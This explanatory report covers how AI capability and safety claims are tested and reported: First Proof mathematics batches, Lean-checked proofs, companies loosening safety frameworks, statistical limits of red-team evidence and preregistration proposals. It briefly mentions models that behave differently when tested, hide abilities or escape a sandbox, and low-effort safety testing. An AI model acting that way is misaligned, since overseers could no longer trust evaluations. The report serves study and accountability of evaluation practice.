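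Epoch has since moved to problems that nobody has solved, so no developer can have the answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 each. A computer checks every proof. Astra solved two and the others solved none. The budget, the problems and the failures are public, which makes Astra's 3% much easier to interpret than o3's 25.2%.

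### What a score announcement must state

An outsider who wants to repeat a score needs the following details, each of which has changed a published result or its meaning:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether customers can use it | The released Llama 4 Maverick ranked 32nd |
| Version of the test and number of questions | FrontierMath went from 180 problems to 290, and Epoch later corrected or removed 42% of the full collection |
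| Prompt, tools and surrounding software | Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set |
| Computing allowance per question | Ten times the tokens raised GPT-5 from 25% to 29% |
| Number of attempts, and how they produce one score | GPT-5 solved 29% in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 |
| Treatment of questions with no answer | Technical errors affected 8 of Grok 4's 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally marked these wrong |
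| Who ran and graded the test, who paid, and who had seen the questions | OpenAI owned the problems on which it announced o3's record |
| Every later change to the score, with the reason | Fable 5.1's score moved three times |

Epoch's own pages come close to this standard. They include the full prompt, the token limits, the code and a dated list of changes. But outsiders can't rerun FrontierMath, because the problems have to stay private, so they must trust Epoch or OpenAI to do it. To get around this, Glazer has suggested collecting 30 new problems, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them. The mathematicians behind First Proof took a similar approach with sealed solutions.

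## First Proof: sealed mathematics problems and blind grading

University mathematicians run First Proof, a series of tests in which AI systems attempt problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, so no model should have seen them in training. The organisers use each problem only once, so, unlike Epoch AI, they can publish the questions and answers afterwards. They ran three batches of ten problems in 2026 and rewrote the rules after the first batch.

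### February: an open experiment

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions and gave everyone about a week to answer them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question came up in one author's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, small results used to prove a larger one. The authors posted their answers at the same time in encrypted form. This works much like a hash commitment, because once the authors release the key, anyone can see what they had written before the attempts came in.

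Participants ran their own systems. The organisers wanted no mathematical help from people but couldn't enforce this, and they didn't formally grade the answers. They also gave public models one attempt at each question. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two was already in circulation. For another problem, an archived copy of an author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models failed to fill in the gaps. The authors had tried to keep their solutions secret but missed both leaks.

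OpenAI used an internal model that it was still training. It posted its attempts on the night the answers came out, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the ten had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five and withdrew the proof for problem 2.

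The same statement described "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts by hand. This can matter a lot if someone can recognise the good answer, as GPT-5's repeated attempts at FrontierMath showed. OpenAI admitted that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. Its five likely successes can't be compared directly with the organisers' two, because the gap could come from a better model, more attempts or human judgment.

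Together, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. But the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to vet, and in some cases couldn't tell how much of the work people had done.

### June: the organisers take over the testing

For the second batch the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and wrote much stricter rules, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out in detail. Each one closes a gap that February had left open:

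| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The organisers run every system on their own cloud account | Undisclosed human help |
| Systems may call only models that the public could use on 28 May | Scores for models that nobody else can get |
| Each system gets one attempt at the ten problems, within 24 hours and with no further input | Hints, and picking the best of several attempts |
| The organisers publish the code, outputs and logs | Claims about cost or autonomy that outsiders can't check |
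| Problem authors describe the novelty, strategy and difficulty of their solution in advance | Deciding afterwards that a problem AI solved was easy |
| Referees see random animal names instead of system names | Favouring or punishing a particular company |
| Two or three experts judge each solution | Relying on informal discussion or one person's opinion |

Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. A solution with a real mathematical gap could still pass if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that no one would need to check the correction. Poor writing or missing citations alone could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

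Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that OpenAI was the only company to accept the rules. Anthropic and Google did not enter, though Anthropic gave money. The other three entrants were academic teams that had each built a harness, software that calls a model many times, checks its work and prompts it to continue.

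| System | Built by | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main component, solved that problem flawlessly, so ProofCouncil could plausibly have passed seven. Technical faults also corrupted part of the run by Momus, the only system built mainly on Google's Gemini, so its score is poor evidence about Gemini's ability.

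Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. This doesn't mean that AI could prove 70% of the lemmas mathematicians work on, because the ten were probably harder than a random sample. The organisers wanted problems that standard methods couldn't solve. Before the test, the authors also tried their problems on several public models that kept no record of the queries, and none of those models solved any of the ten.

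The referee reports show why the grading needed specialists. On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (that is, with a negligible set of exceptions). The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by a new route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had.

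The descriptions written in advance were also informative. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on problem 6, and two systems solved it flawlessly. Guth had spent about two weeks on problem 4, working on it a third of the time, and no system came close. The time a problem takes a person is evidently a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang had estimated a 40–50% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would handle the hardest step of problem 8, and all four systems failed. Richard Schwartz had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to problem 2 that didn't resemble his own. All three passing solutions followed his earlier paper, and two of them didn't cite it.

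### October: penalties for wrong answers

For the third batch, the organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the answers. Anthropic entered this time, with a system called Siege built on Claude Opus 5.5. Another team entered Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately.

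Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that declined to answer scored 0. If a right answer always earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a 30% chance of being right would expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 from answering, so it should decline. Answering would have a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

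The numbers of correct answers in the table come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies the simplified scoring from the example, so it is not the official total.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total under simplified scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | +8 |
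| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 | 3 | 0 | +4 |
| MerLean (academic team) | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | 3 | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Humanize (Kimi K3) | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege solved fewer problems than MerLean but ranks higher if wrong answers are penalized. That ranking makes sense for a mathematician who would have to read every proof, since a convincing wrong one can waste days. But First Proof (2026) put the number of correct answers in its headline, and wrong guesses don't lower that number, so a company that cares mainly about the headline still has an incentive to answer all ten problems.

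ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra $36, both much less than in June. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Comparisons within the batch are the fairest available, but they are imperfect. Jiang and colleagues note that the top three systems in the table had web search on, which implies that Siege and Humanize did not.

### Why the three batches don't form a trend

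The best public model's results were two in February, five in June and seven in October, but the tests differed too much for these numbers to measure progress. The maximum length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The organisers judged the models' answers informally in February, with four categories in June, and with a numerical score in October. The June problems were also screened against newer models than the February ones, so the starting difficulty changed as AI improved.

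Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system that solves 80% of such problems in the long run would get seven or fewer right in about 32% of batches of ten, and nine or more in about 38%. First Proof's announcement says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each improved by two. For ProofCouncil, that apparently counts the problem it lost to a technical error in June, because the published decisions give it six passes, not seven. AI systems surely got better at mathematics between June and October, but these scores are a small part of the evidence.

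Running a new system on an old batch is a weaker test, because the answers are public by then. The UCLA group ran its newer harness, Ansatz, on the June problems in September and reported nine full solutions, or ten passes counting a partial answer. The harness had no web access, but outsiders can't easily rule out that the underlying model had seen the solutions in training. A language model also graded the answers, and the same study shows why that is risky. When AI workers in one version of the harness approved their own intermediate results, a fresh AI reviewer rejected 20 of the 206 results it rechecked.

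### Proofs that a computer can check

First Proof needs referees because the systems write their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Developers increasingly publish a second version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can run it, so outsiders can check a proof without trusting the developer, knowing how the model works or understanding the mathematics.

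*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how quickly a Lean proof can be checked. After Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November, dozens of people rebuilt it on their own machines within a day, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two organisations that support Lean jointly certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Fukui had also tried, on a reviewer's advice, to write one of their own arguments in Lean, and found exactly where it failed by doing so.

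The two organisations had to certify the statement separately because the kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. If a careless translation made a famous conjecture apply only to whole numbers that are both even and odd, the conjecture would be trivially true, because no such numbers exist, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof doesn't show whether the result is new or how much people contributed.

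In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from Paul Erdős's collection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers, and that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post. A Lean version of those proofs would have passed the kernel without revealing the mistake, because the kernel doesn't check whether a proof is new.

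OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 contained 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but when the paper was written, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The paper also reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The number of attempts matters as much as the proofs for judging the model's ability, because it gives a success rate of about 9%, or 6% for full solutions.

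Much less is known about how the model found them. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), but it published the prompts for only ten. Leech and colleagues put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, based on OpenAI's statement that each took about three hours of ordinary computing. First Proof's logs show these details directly, because the organisers ran the systems and monitored every token. For the October release, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the human help and the cost, even where they can check the theorem themselves.

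### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

The year's most bitter argument about AI and mathematics was over who had an idea first. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof, so the theorem is not in doubt.

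The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says that the prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports both accounts. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that infinite speeds can occur even without an outside force. The result is strong, but its publication can't show what they knew in August.

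A dated commitment could have shown that. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a fingerprint of their draft before September, they could now reveal the draft and prove that they already had the method. OpenAI could also have published a fingerprint of its agents' instructions when the run began, then revealed the instructions later to show whether staff had pointed the agents towards a particular method.

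Neither commitment would settle the main accusation. Two groups can find the same method independently, so an earlier draft by Buckmaster and Alpöge wouldn't prove that OpenAI had used it. The instructions wouldn't show where OpenAI's staff got an idea, and even if they mentioned no method, the model could have learned something from Buckmaster's prompts. To test that, an outsider would need OpenAI's records of which user data it kept and what it trained on. Mathematicians would still disagree about how much credit an unfinished idea deserves.

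The First Proof organisers anticipated a version of this risk. In February they noted that Google would keep their test queries for three days and OpenAI for 30 days, even with training switched off. From June they allowed authors to discuss candidate problems only with models on a service that kept no data. A mathematician who develops an unpublished proof with a company's ordinary tools doesn't have that protection, and the company may be working on the same problem.

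### Money, labour and missing models

First Proof's method takes a lot of work for so few questions. In June, 30 referees produced about 100 recommendations on 39 solutions, most of them in two days of meetings at Harvard. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Suitable problems are also scarce. The organisers estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year. Each of the October problems had at least one correct solution, so the next batches will probably need harder problems with longer proofs, which take longer to referee. Asking for Lean versions could spare the referees from checking correctness, but they would still have to judge the formal statement, the writing and the citations.

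The people running elaborate harnesses bear most of the computing costs. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 in June cost $951 and was wrong. The organisers worry that mathematicians without large budgets will be shut out of research that depends on such systems.

The companies being tested also help to pay for the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have given unrestricted donations, and Google's charitable arm supported the October batch alongside private funds and DARPA, the American defence research agency. The organisers spend company money on creating problems and paying referees, but not on paying themselves. Problem authors for the June batch agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. As with Google DeepMind's gift to CASP, a donor could influence what the organisers test more easily than the scores.

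First Proof excludes unreleased models because its organisers want to tell mathematicians about tools they can use. This avoids the confusion that followed o3's FrontierMath score, but it also means that First Proof can't measure the most capable systems. OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model a week before First Proof announced GPT-6 Astra's score of seven out of ten. The organisers could run a separate category for unreleased models under the same rules and label the results accordingly. A company would then have to let outsiders run its model once and publish whatever it produced, including the failures.

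## Company safety thresholds and preregistered evaluations

First Proof's referees could read a proof and find its errors, but outsiders have nothing comparable to grade when a company announces that a model is safe enough to release. They can often read the company's safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches them. A typical commitment is to withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until strong safeguards are in place.

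A company's safety framework works somewhat like a preregistration, because the company publishes its rule before it builds the model, and outsiders can later compare the rule with what the company did. But the company also runs the tests, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and can rewrite the rule at any time.

### How two frameworks changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, introduced the four-level risk ratings that AI Digest's forecasters later tried to predict. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before it had the matching safeguards. Both companies later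 loosened their policies, and each time a threshold was close:

| Date | Change | How close a threshold was |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework | It had rated several models medium, one level below the point at which it couldn't release them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Two months earlier, it had warned that its models would soon reach the high threshold for biological weapons |
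| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand employees with access to systems that handle model weights | Eight days later, it released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own | It was finding it hard to rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold for automating research |

OpenAI said the framework should cover only risks that meet certain criteria, including that the harm be measurable and severe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. This is reasonable, since a persuasive chatbot is unlikely to kill thousands of people at once. But OpenAI stopped publishing the persuasion rating just as it was becoming informative, so outsiders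 can't tell whether any later model would have reached "high".

OpenAI reasoned that its own caution prevents less harm if a rival's dangerous system is already available. It committed to announcing any adjustment it made for this reason and to keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors carried on. Anthropic replaced its promise with regular risk reports, including the August one that METR compared with a private version.

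These arguments may be correct, but the companies could have foreseen competition when they made the promises. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports.

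The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, because companies learn the most about a threshold when a model approaches it, and honest revisions would also tend to come then. Ryan Greenblatt, who later analysed Amodei's coding forecast, objected to Anthropic's security change because it came so late that Anthropic looked as if it had weakened the requirement in order to meet it. Applying a looser standard only to models whose training began after its publication would remove the suspicion. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or publicly admit an exception.

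### A dispute over wording

Even an unchanged framework can be too vague to settle a dispute. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model high for cybersecurity, and that its framework calls for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

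OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the model's system card that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. That may well have been the original intention, but readers can't check, because OpenAI published the clarification together with its conclusion about the model, as it later did with the definition of a research intern.

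### Google's late report

A company can also follow its rule but publish the evidence too late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to set risk thresholds and be open about how they applied them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until 16 April. The six-page report omitted the results of tests under Google's own safety framework. A fuller version that spring showed that the model had crossed an early-warning line for help with hacking, but not the threshold itself.

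Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental and that a full report would follow when the model became generally available. That label matters little in judging whether the model was dangerous, since anyone could already use it. Google may have finished its tests before the release, as it was supposed to, but a report published three weeks later can't show this. Many clinical trial sponsors take much longer and have a year to report, but trial results usually inform later decisions about a treatment, whereas the Gemini report was supposed to justify a release that had already happened.

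### Why a safety claim is harder to check

A single success can show that a model has a capability. If a model writes a correct proof, readers know it can write that proof. A safety claim is about what a model won't do in response to any request people might send, and no test can cover every request.

Suppose testers send a model n dangerous requests and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

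(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and a million requests of the same kind could produce up to 10,000 harmful answers. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

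Even this modest guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings each of ten basic requests, and the model treats rewordings alike, testers really have ten trials, and the bound is about 26%.
- The requests are representative of real use. Attackers will look for whatever the testers left out.
- The grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.
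- The tested model is the one that customers get, with the same safeguards.
- The model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Some models can tell when someone is testing them and may perform differently.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a model's rate of harmful responses is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, the reader should lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to about 43%.

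The benchmark is therefore good evidence about common harms but provides almost none about rare ones. Kaur calculates that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the worse rate is the true one if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons is that rare, but the same limit applies to any catastrophic failure that is.

A skilled attack team can provide much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose its methods would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 prompts from a benchmark testing for a 0.1% harm rate. But if the team would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt wouldn't change the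 odds. Companies often publish only how often attacks succeed, which doesn't show how well the attacks distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

### Reporting the result that would have changed the conclusion

Because a clean result can mean so little, readers need to know what the testers would have counted as a bad one. This is the most useful question in a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, non-profits, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each:

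| Group | What a company has to report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threat the test concerns, and which scores would show that the capability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | Number and type of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how reliable the graders are |
| Model elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and the effort made to bring out its best performance |
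| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why a comparison makes no sense |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreement |

In the last group, a company earns half a point if it states what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For the full point, it must also state whether it had registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A company can meet this requirement by stating that it registered nothing, and the reporting template includes a "was not registered" option, so a perfect score is not evidence of preregistration. The standard probably allows this deliberately, since it grades how openly a company reports and not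 how well it tested.

STREAM also calls for forecasts of how much the model might improve in the three to six months after release, as users find better ways to prompt it. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish estimates of how long their models will stay below the next threshold. Some of these estimates have turned out well. In February 2025 OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross its high threshold for biological risk, and in July it began treating ChatGPT agent as having crossed it. But OpenAI both made the forecast and judged whether it came true, and it described the July decision as a precaution.

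*Evaluation Cards* reports an audit of more than 100,000 published results, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second figure to compare. Where a developer and an outsider had both published results, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none.

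### PREP-Eval, step by step

STREAM covers what to write afterwards. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out what evaluators should do from the start, in six phases:

1. Goals. The evaluators write down why they are testing the system, what they will measure and what would count as success. They also list their resources and foreseeable problems.
2. Design. They compare the available tests, choose one and justify the choice, then decide how to analyse the results.
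3. Plan. They set a timetable, circulate the plan for comment, and submit it to a repository that records the date. This is the preregistration.
4. Data collection. They check the data, run a small pilot, record any change to the plan, and then run the full test.
5. Analysis. They carry out the planned analysis, measure the uncertainty and look into anything odd.
6. Conclusions. They decide what the results show and what to do next, then complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

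The plan can be public or private. Carro and colleagues think that outside comments on the plan discourage people from registering a test they have already run. If a reviewer asks for even a small change, the finished test won't match the revised plan.

The protocol has had little practical testing. The paper applies it to five existing studies, including one that searched for prompts that made GPT-3 state falsehoods, and to one invented case. Nobody in these examples followed it from the beginning. The protocol also doesn't cover whether the results justify releasing the model, which is the decision the public cares about most. Carro and colleagues reason that the answer depends on the use, since a 1% error rate may be fine for sorting images but catastrophic for driving a car.

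### A worked threshold

STREAM includes a sample threshold for a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with a science degree score 60%. The hypothetical company in the example registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill, because answering the questions is easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be weak evidence of the skill and would lead to more tests.

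That rule is a good start, but it leaves room for choice after the results come in. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. Against a 60% line, the average rules the danger out and the best run doesn't. A fuller plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | The version intended for release, tested without its safeguards |
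| Test | 200 private questions, on which novices average 60% |
| Effort | At least 100 hours of work on prompts and tools, using separate practice questions |
| Score | One final run with the best method found in practice |
| Danger ruled out | The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below 60% |
| Any other result | The company keeps its strictest safeguards and runs a trial with human novices |
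| Departures from the plan | The report gives the result with and without each change |

The interval allows for luck, and its upper end for a score s on n questions is about s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n). A model that answers 108 of the 200 questions correctly scores 54%, with an upper end of 59.8%, so it passes. Had the company specified the more usual two-sided interval, which uses 1.96 instead of 1.645, the upper end would be 60.9% and the same model would fail. Both methods are reasonable, so without a preregistered plan a company could choose whichever gave the result it wanted.

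If the model gets 116 questions right, or 58%, a press release could truthfully say that it did worse than novices. But under the plan, the upper end is about 63.7%, so the company hasn't ruled out the danger and has to run the trial.

The entry on effort is just as important. Developers work hard to get high scores on most benchmarks, but a low score on a safety evaluation makes release easier. A company could get a low score by prompting the model lazily, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

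A single test seldom settles how risky a model is. STREAM's other sample rule raises the risk rating if a model meets at least three of five conditions. Two of these are that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points and that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. A combined rule stops a company from deciding afterwards which test was the important one. It can also look arbitrary in close cases, because a model that meets two conditions and narrowly misses the other three keeps the lower rating. But readers would see how narrowly it missed.

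### Whether any developer has done this

No developer appears to have published a plan like this, with a verifiable date, before testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The companies' safety frameworks come closest, but their thresholds are usually verbal descriptions. For example, OpenAI's high threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and the company can interpret that word after it sees the results.

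Companies sometimes publish numerical thresholds, but together with the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it reported a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would add only limited risk. The result was below that threshold, but so close that Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway. This counts in the company's favour, because it decided against its own commercial interest. However, readers have only Anthropic's word that it chose the threshold before it saw the result.

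The companies haven't promised to preregister their tests either. McCaslin and colleagues quote the companies' 2025 commitments. OpenAI committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic committed to publishing key information without sensitive details. Both commitments cover reports written after testing.

According to Carro and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute preregisters its evaluations and has found that this speeds up the work without lowering its quality. This weakens the argument that registration is too slow for AI, although the institute doesn't sell models and so faces less pressure over release dates.

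### Objections, and depositing plans in confidence

The most serious objection to publishing plans is that they could reveal sensitive information. A detailed test plan could show someone which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Even a threshold published alone might reveal how capable the company expects its next model to be.

STREAM deals with this by letting a company leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. A company could deposit its test plans in the same way:

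1. Before testing begins, the company sends the full plan to the institute and publishes a hash commitment to it.
2. The institute checks that the plan names a result that would change the company's conclusion, and sends the plan back if it doesn't.
3. The company runs the tests and gives the institute all the results.
4. The institute publishes a short statement with the date of the plan, any departures from it and whether the model crossed the threshold.

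Readers would learn whether the company kept to its plan, but they wouldn't see any dangerous questions. The institute would also know how many plans the company had deposited, so the company couldn't deposit several and reveal only the most convenient one.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The company may already have tested the model privately, so the institute would need a holdout set of its own questions. The institute also needs the right to publish its statement even if the company objects. If the company can withdraw access at will, the institute may be reluctant to report a failure. METR's right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence is a useful precedent.

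Rapid changes to models don't necessarily rule out preregistration, because a company knows months in advance that it will test its next model for biological risk. It could register the test once, with a rule for which versions it applies to, and reuse the plan. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit tests on very short timelines, and companies have sometimes given their safety staff only days to test a model. But if there isn't time even to reuse a registered plan, there is probably too little time to interpret the results properly.

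Plans also need revision, because testers discover broken questions and better ways of prompting. STREAM and PREP-Eval both allow changes but ask evaluators to record them openly, much as clinical trial registries keep every earlier version of an entry. The remaining drawback is paperwork, which Carro and colleagues admit is considerable. They think this is partly offset because a written plan exposes flaws before anyone runs the test. The extra work seems small for a test that decides whether a company can release a possibly dangerous model, but it would be harder to justify for the hundreds of routine checks that companies run during development.

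### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Hirst and Hossain, two lawyers who reviewed the state's new AI laws, call SB 53 the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for such models.

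| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the largest models, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Companies that sign |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Report on a new model | Publish by the time of release | Give it to the AI Office, normally before release |
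| What the public sees | The framework and the report, with sensitive details removed | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state, normally within 15 days | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

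The 30-day rule in SB 53 helps with shifting frameworks because a company must now publicly explain each important change, but the company can still loosen a threshold shortly before a release. The European code gives officials more information than SB 53 does, but gives the public less. It requires companies to estimate when their models will reach the next risk level, which gives regulators a dated forecast to check. Carro and colleagues add that signatories must use up-to-date tests and draw on independent information when designing them. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires companies to register their test plans.

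Fortune notes that SB 53 also bars companies from making misleading statements about their compliance. This lets the state punish a company that breaks its own framework, but it could also reward vagueness, because a promise to act if a model scores above 60% on a named test is much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The law requires companies to describe their thresholds but lets them decide how precise to be.

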